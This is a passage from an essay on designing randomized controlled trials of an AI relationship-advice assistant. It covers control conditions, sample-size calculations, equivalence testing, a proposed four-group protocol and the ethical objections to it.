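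Participants' expectations of benefit should differ least between the question-only chatbot and the full assistant, because both are AIs that respond to what people write. This makes the comparison valuable, even though it tests only the effect of the model's content.

Some trials keep expectations similar by giving the control group the same kind of activity with different content. In *A "growth mindset of mental health" intervention*, the control group's activity promoted the benefits of digital technology at work. A similar control would not separate the effect of the user's writing from the effect of the AI's replies, because people who write about technology at work do not put their own problem into words.

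A few minutes into the session, researchers can ask all participants how much they expect the program to help. They should report these ratings but not adjust the results for them, because an impressive reply from the assistant may already have raised them. If the writing group expects much less help than the assistant group, part of the assistant's advantage may come from participants' expectations.

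### What to measure and when

A trial should measure feelings both shortly after the session and weeks later, because writing and replies can have different immediate and lasting effects. For a disagreement with a partner, a follow-up at two weeks gives people time to act on what they wrote or read. A follow-up at three months would show whether the quarrel had returned.

Studies can measure outcomes other than mood, and a model may affect beliefs and behaviour differently. *Bloom* (2025) compares versions of a physical activity program with and without a language model. Activity scores, which give more weight to strenuous exercise, rose by 334 with the model and 346 without it, though they varied too widely to rule out a real difference. A score for how adequate people thought their activity was rose by 1.21 points with the model and 0.76 without it.

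For relationship advice, researchers could ask whether people have talked to their partner about the disagreement and whether they have reached an agreement. They could also have people write down, without help, what they plan to do next, and ask raters who don't know which group each person was in to score the plans. People should write these plans after the main questionnaire at two weeks, because writing a plan also makes them put their thoughts into words.

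Another possible outcome is how accurately participants predict their partner's ratings of five statements about the quarrel, such as "Seeing my family at New Year matters to me." If both people consent, the partner can rate the same statements separately. Accurate predictions would show that the participant understood the partner's view. An assistant could improve that understanding with a good question or damage it with a confident wrong guess. Couples who consent may be getting on better than others, so this should not be the main outcome.

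### Fixing the analysis in advance

A trial with several groups, outcomes and measurement dates will probably show some differences by chance. Researchers should therefore preregister the trial, which means publishing their plan before it begins. The plan should name one main comparison, one main outcome and one date for measuring it, and list every reason for excluding participants. For an AI trial, the plan should also include the model's version and full instructions, and researchers should avoid changing either during the trial.

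*Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* also recommends intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps people in the group they were assigned to, whatever they do afterwards. Someone who closes the chatbot after one reply is still counted in the chatbot group. So is someone whose app crashes, because ordinary users will have crashes too.

Researchers should therefore also send the later questionnaires to people who quit. For those who don't answer, the guide recommends methods such as multiple imputation, which fills in each missing score several times using the rest of the data and accounts for the uncertainty. It advises against dropping these people or assuming that their scores stayed the same after the last one recorded.

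Some people in the writing group will also ask a chatbot about their problem at home. If the assistant's true advantage is 0.25 standard deviations and a fifth of the writing group gets the same benefit elsewhere, the measured advantage will be 0.20. The researchers should ask about outside chatbot use at follow-up but keep those people in the analysis, since they may differ from the rest.

### How many people a comparison needs

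The number of people needed depends mainly on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose each group has n people and scores have a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two group averages has a variance of 2/n, so its standard error is √(2/n).

To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, the true difference, d, must be about 2.80 standard errors. This is 1.96 to reach the threshold plus 0.84 to exceed it four times out of five. Setting d = 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

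n per group ≈ 15.7/d²

For d = 0.3, n is 15.7/0.09, or about 175. For d = 0.15, the average effect of expressive writing, n is 15.7/0.0225, or about 700, because halving the difference quadruples the number of people needed.

Detecting an interaction requires more people because an interaction is a difference between two differences. To find out whether replies help more after writing, researchers subtract the effect of replies without writing from their effect with writing. Each estimated effect has a variance of 2/n, so the interaction has a variance of 4/n. Repeating the calculation gives n ≈ 31.4/d², which is twice as many people in each group, and there are four groups instead of two.

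| Size in standard deviations | Simple difference, per group (total for two groups) | Interaction, per group (total for four groups) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 (126) | 126 (504) |
| 0.3 | 175 (350) | 350 (1,400) |
| 0.2 | 393 (786) | 785 (3,140) |
| 0.15 | 700 (1,400) | 1,400 (5,600) |

In the invented example of the quarrel, the interaction was 0.3 points, or 0.15 standard deviations if distress scores had a standard deviation of 2. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 5,600 people, so most research teams would do better to choose one simple comparison.

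Adjusting for the scores people had before the session reduces these sample sizes. If those scores correlate at 0.5 with follow-up scores, the adjustment removes a quarter of the variance (0.5²), so the trial needs a quarter fewer people.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Mohr and colleagues warn that comparisons between a full treatment and one of its components often include too few people. Freedland and colleagues add that a non-significant difference is not evidence of equivalence.

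Before running an equivalence test, researchers must choose the largest difference they consider unimportant. If they choose 0.2 standard deviations, they can conclude that two conditions are equivalent only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. A non-inferiority test is used to check only whether one condition is worse than the other by more than the chosen margin. For example, guided writing is cheaper and more private than an assistant, so a health service may only want to know that it is not much worse.

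Suppose the non-inferiority margin is 0.2 and the assistant's estimated advantage over guided writing is 0.05, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.17. Guided writing is non-inferior because the interval rules out a disadvantage of 0.2. If the estimate is instead 0.10, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.22, the trial is inconclusive because it shows neither that guided writing is non-inferior nor that the assistant is significantly better.

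If the two are truly equal, the number of people needed per group for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test is again 15.7 divided by the square of the margin, or about 700 for a margin of 0.15. Showing equivalence takes more people because the confidence interval has to stay within the margin on both sides. The number per group is then about 21 divided by the square of the margin, or 525 for a margin of 0.2.

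The non-inferiority margin must also be small compared with the assistant's benefit. If the assistant is only 0.2 better than doing nothing, a margin of 0.2 would let guided writing count as non-inferior even if it had no effect. For this reason, Freedland and colleagues say that the comparison in a non-inferiority trial must be the current standard of care. Quarrels about New Year have no standard treatment, so the trial needs an assessment-only group to show that the assistant works.

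### A protocol for a relationship-advice assistant

The following protocol is an untested proposal. Its main question is whether an assistant reduces distress about a disagreement more than guided writing does after two weeks.

The researchers recruit 2,000 adults who have a current disagreement with a partner. They exclude anyone who reports violence or fear of their partner and direct those people to specialist help. Everyone rates their distress about the disagreement from 0 to 10, and a computer randomly assigns 500 people to each group.

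| Group | What happens in the session |
|---|---|
| Assessment only | They fill in the questionnaires and carry on as usual |
| Guided writing | They describe the disagreement, then answer fixed questions about what they hoped for, how a fair-minded friend would see it and what they could do next |
| Question-only chatbot | They describe the disagreement, then answer questions that a current model writes in response |
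| Full assistant | They describe the disagreement, then talk to the same model, which can also give advice, information, interpretation and reassurance |

The last three groups have 20 minutes in the same chat window and see the same opening prompt. They don't learn which group they are in until they have sent their first message, so researchers can use that message as a baseline when comparing the three groups. After the final questionnaire, everyone gets access to the full assistant.

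The assessment-only group is still worth having because designs that add or remove one component can't evaluate the whole treatment on their own. Goldberg, Sun and colleagues (2023) make this point in *Selecting and describing control conditions in mobile health randomized controlled trials*, though they rate such designs as very strong evidence about the component itself.

If 400 people in each group answer at two weeks, and their earlier and later scores correlate at 0.5, the margin of error for any comparison between two groups is about 0.12 standard deviations. The trial then has a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 0.4 points on the distress scale (standard deviation 2). If the true difference is zero, the trial has an 81% chance of showing that the groups are equivalent within 0.2 standard deviations.

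The researchers first look at the assistant's advantage over guided writing:

- If the whole interval is above zero, the replies helped. If it is also above 0.2, they helped by an amount that matters.
- If the whole interval is between −0.2 and 0.2, guided writing did about as well.
- If the whole interval is below zero, people would have been better off with guided writing.
- If none of these is true, the trial has not settled the question.

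The other groups help explain the result. The next table uses invented numbers to show some possible patterns, measured as improvement over the assessment-only group in standard deviations. Real results would be less tidy.

| Guided writing | Question-only chatbot | Full assistant | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Fixed questions do as much good as an AI |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Tailored questions, or the belief that an AI is responding, produce the benefit |
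| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | The benefit depends on model content |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 | Writing, tailored questions and model content each add something |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | The question-only chatbot frustrated people, so it is a poor guide to the value of advice |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | The advice was harmful or replaced people's own thinking |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | People improved only as much as they would have anyway |

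The pattern in which each part adds 0.15 would be hardest to recognise because the trial has only about a 69% chance of detecting each step.

If only the full assistant helped, the researchers should check whether its advice had led users to write much more. If all three programs helped equally, articulation would be the obvious explanation, but the benefit might come from writing about anything, since even neutral writing beat a waitlist in Gerger and colleagues' review. To rule that out, the study would need another group, which could spend 20 minutes answering questions about a neutral topic, such as their living rooms.

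### A cheaper version with two groups

A team with less money could compare only guided writing and the full assistant, with 250 people in each group. If 200 people per group answered at two weeks, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.24, and the estimated difference would have a margin of error of about 0.17. This version would cost roughly a quarter as much as the full protocol.

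This version can show whether the replies as a whole are better than a good worksheet, but not whether either is better than nothing, or whether any advantage comes from the assistant's questions or its advice.

Other teams should choose a different pair of conditions. A developer deciding whether to make an assistant give less advice should compare it with a chatbot that only asks questions, and a university deciding whether to offer an assistant should compare it with what its students already have.

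Freedland and colleagues would probably prefer the smaller trial, because they argue that it is better to answer one question well than several poorly. They warn that even a third group adds expense and can produce patterns of results that are hard to interpret. The four-group protocol names one main comparison and sets out the possible patterns in advance, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

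### Objections

The full protocol is large, but several trials of AI conversation have already recruited about 2,000 people. Brown and colleagues paid each smoker £5 for a conversation and a follow-up survey a week later. At three times that rate, payments to 2,000 people would total £30,000, excluding recruitment fees and staff. That is a small amount for a company with many users to spend on finding out whether its advice helps.

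Withholding replies from people who want help with an everyday quarrel does them little harm, since they can still talk to friends or use another chatbot, and they get the assistant after the final questionnaire. Researchers should not ask them to avoid other help, because that could seem unfair and could also exaggerate the assistant's benefit.

Choosing a comparison condition is ethically harder when participants are at serious risk. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* suggests using waitlists or usual care in high-risk trials, because they tend to produce larger differences, so the trial can be smaller. But Mohr and colleagues consider an untreated group less acceptable when people have a severe disorder and an effective treatment exists. A fair solution is to give everyone their usual care and randomly assign them to receive either guided writing or the assistant as well.

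Yoked replies also raise the problem of deception. Consent forms in drug trials tell patients that they may get a placebo, and a form here could say that some replies may not respond to what the person wrote. This warning could make people in every group more suspicious, but it would be honest. Researchers should show one person's reply to another only if the first person has agreed. A separate safety check should screen what people write, because someone who mentions suicide or violence must not receive a reply written for someone else.

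A last objection is that these conditions are artificial. Freedland and colleagues generally favour comparisons with something people might use, but they make an exception when a trial needs an artificial group to isolate one ingredient. Yoked replies need that exception, but guided writing and question-only chatbots don't, because a service could offer either now.

Paying people to write for 20 minutes is artificial in any group. Testing whether a chatbot gets more people to write at all would take a separate trial in which nobody is paid to use it.
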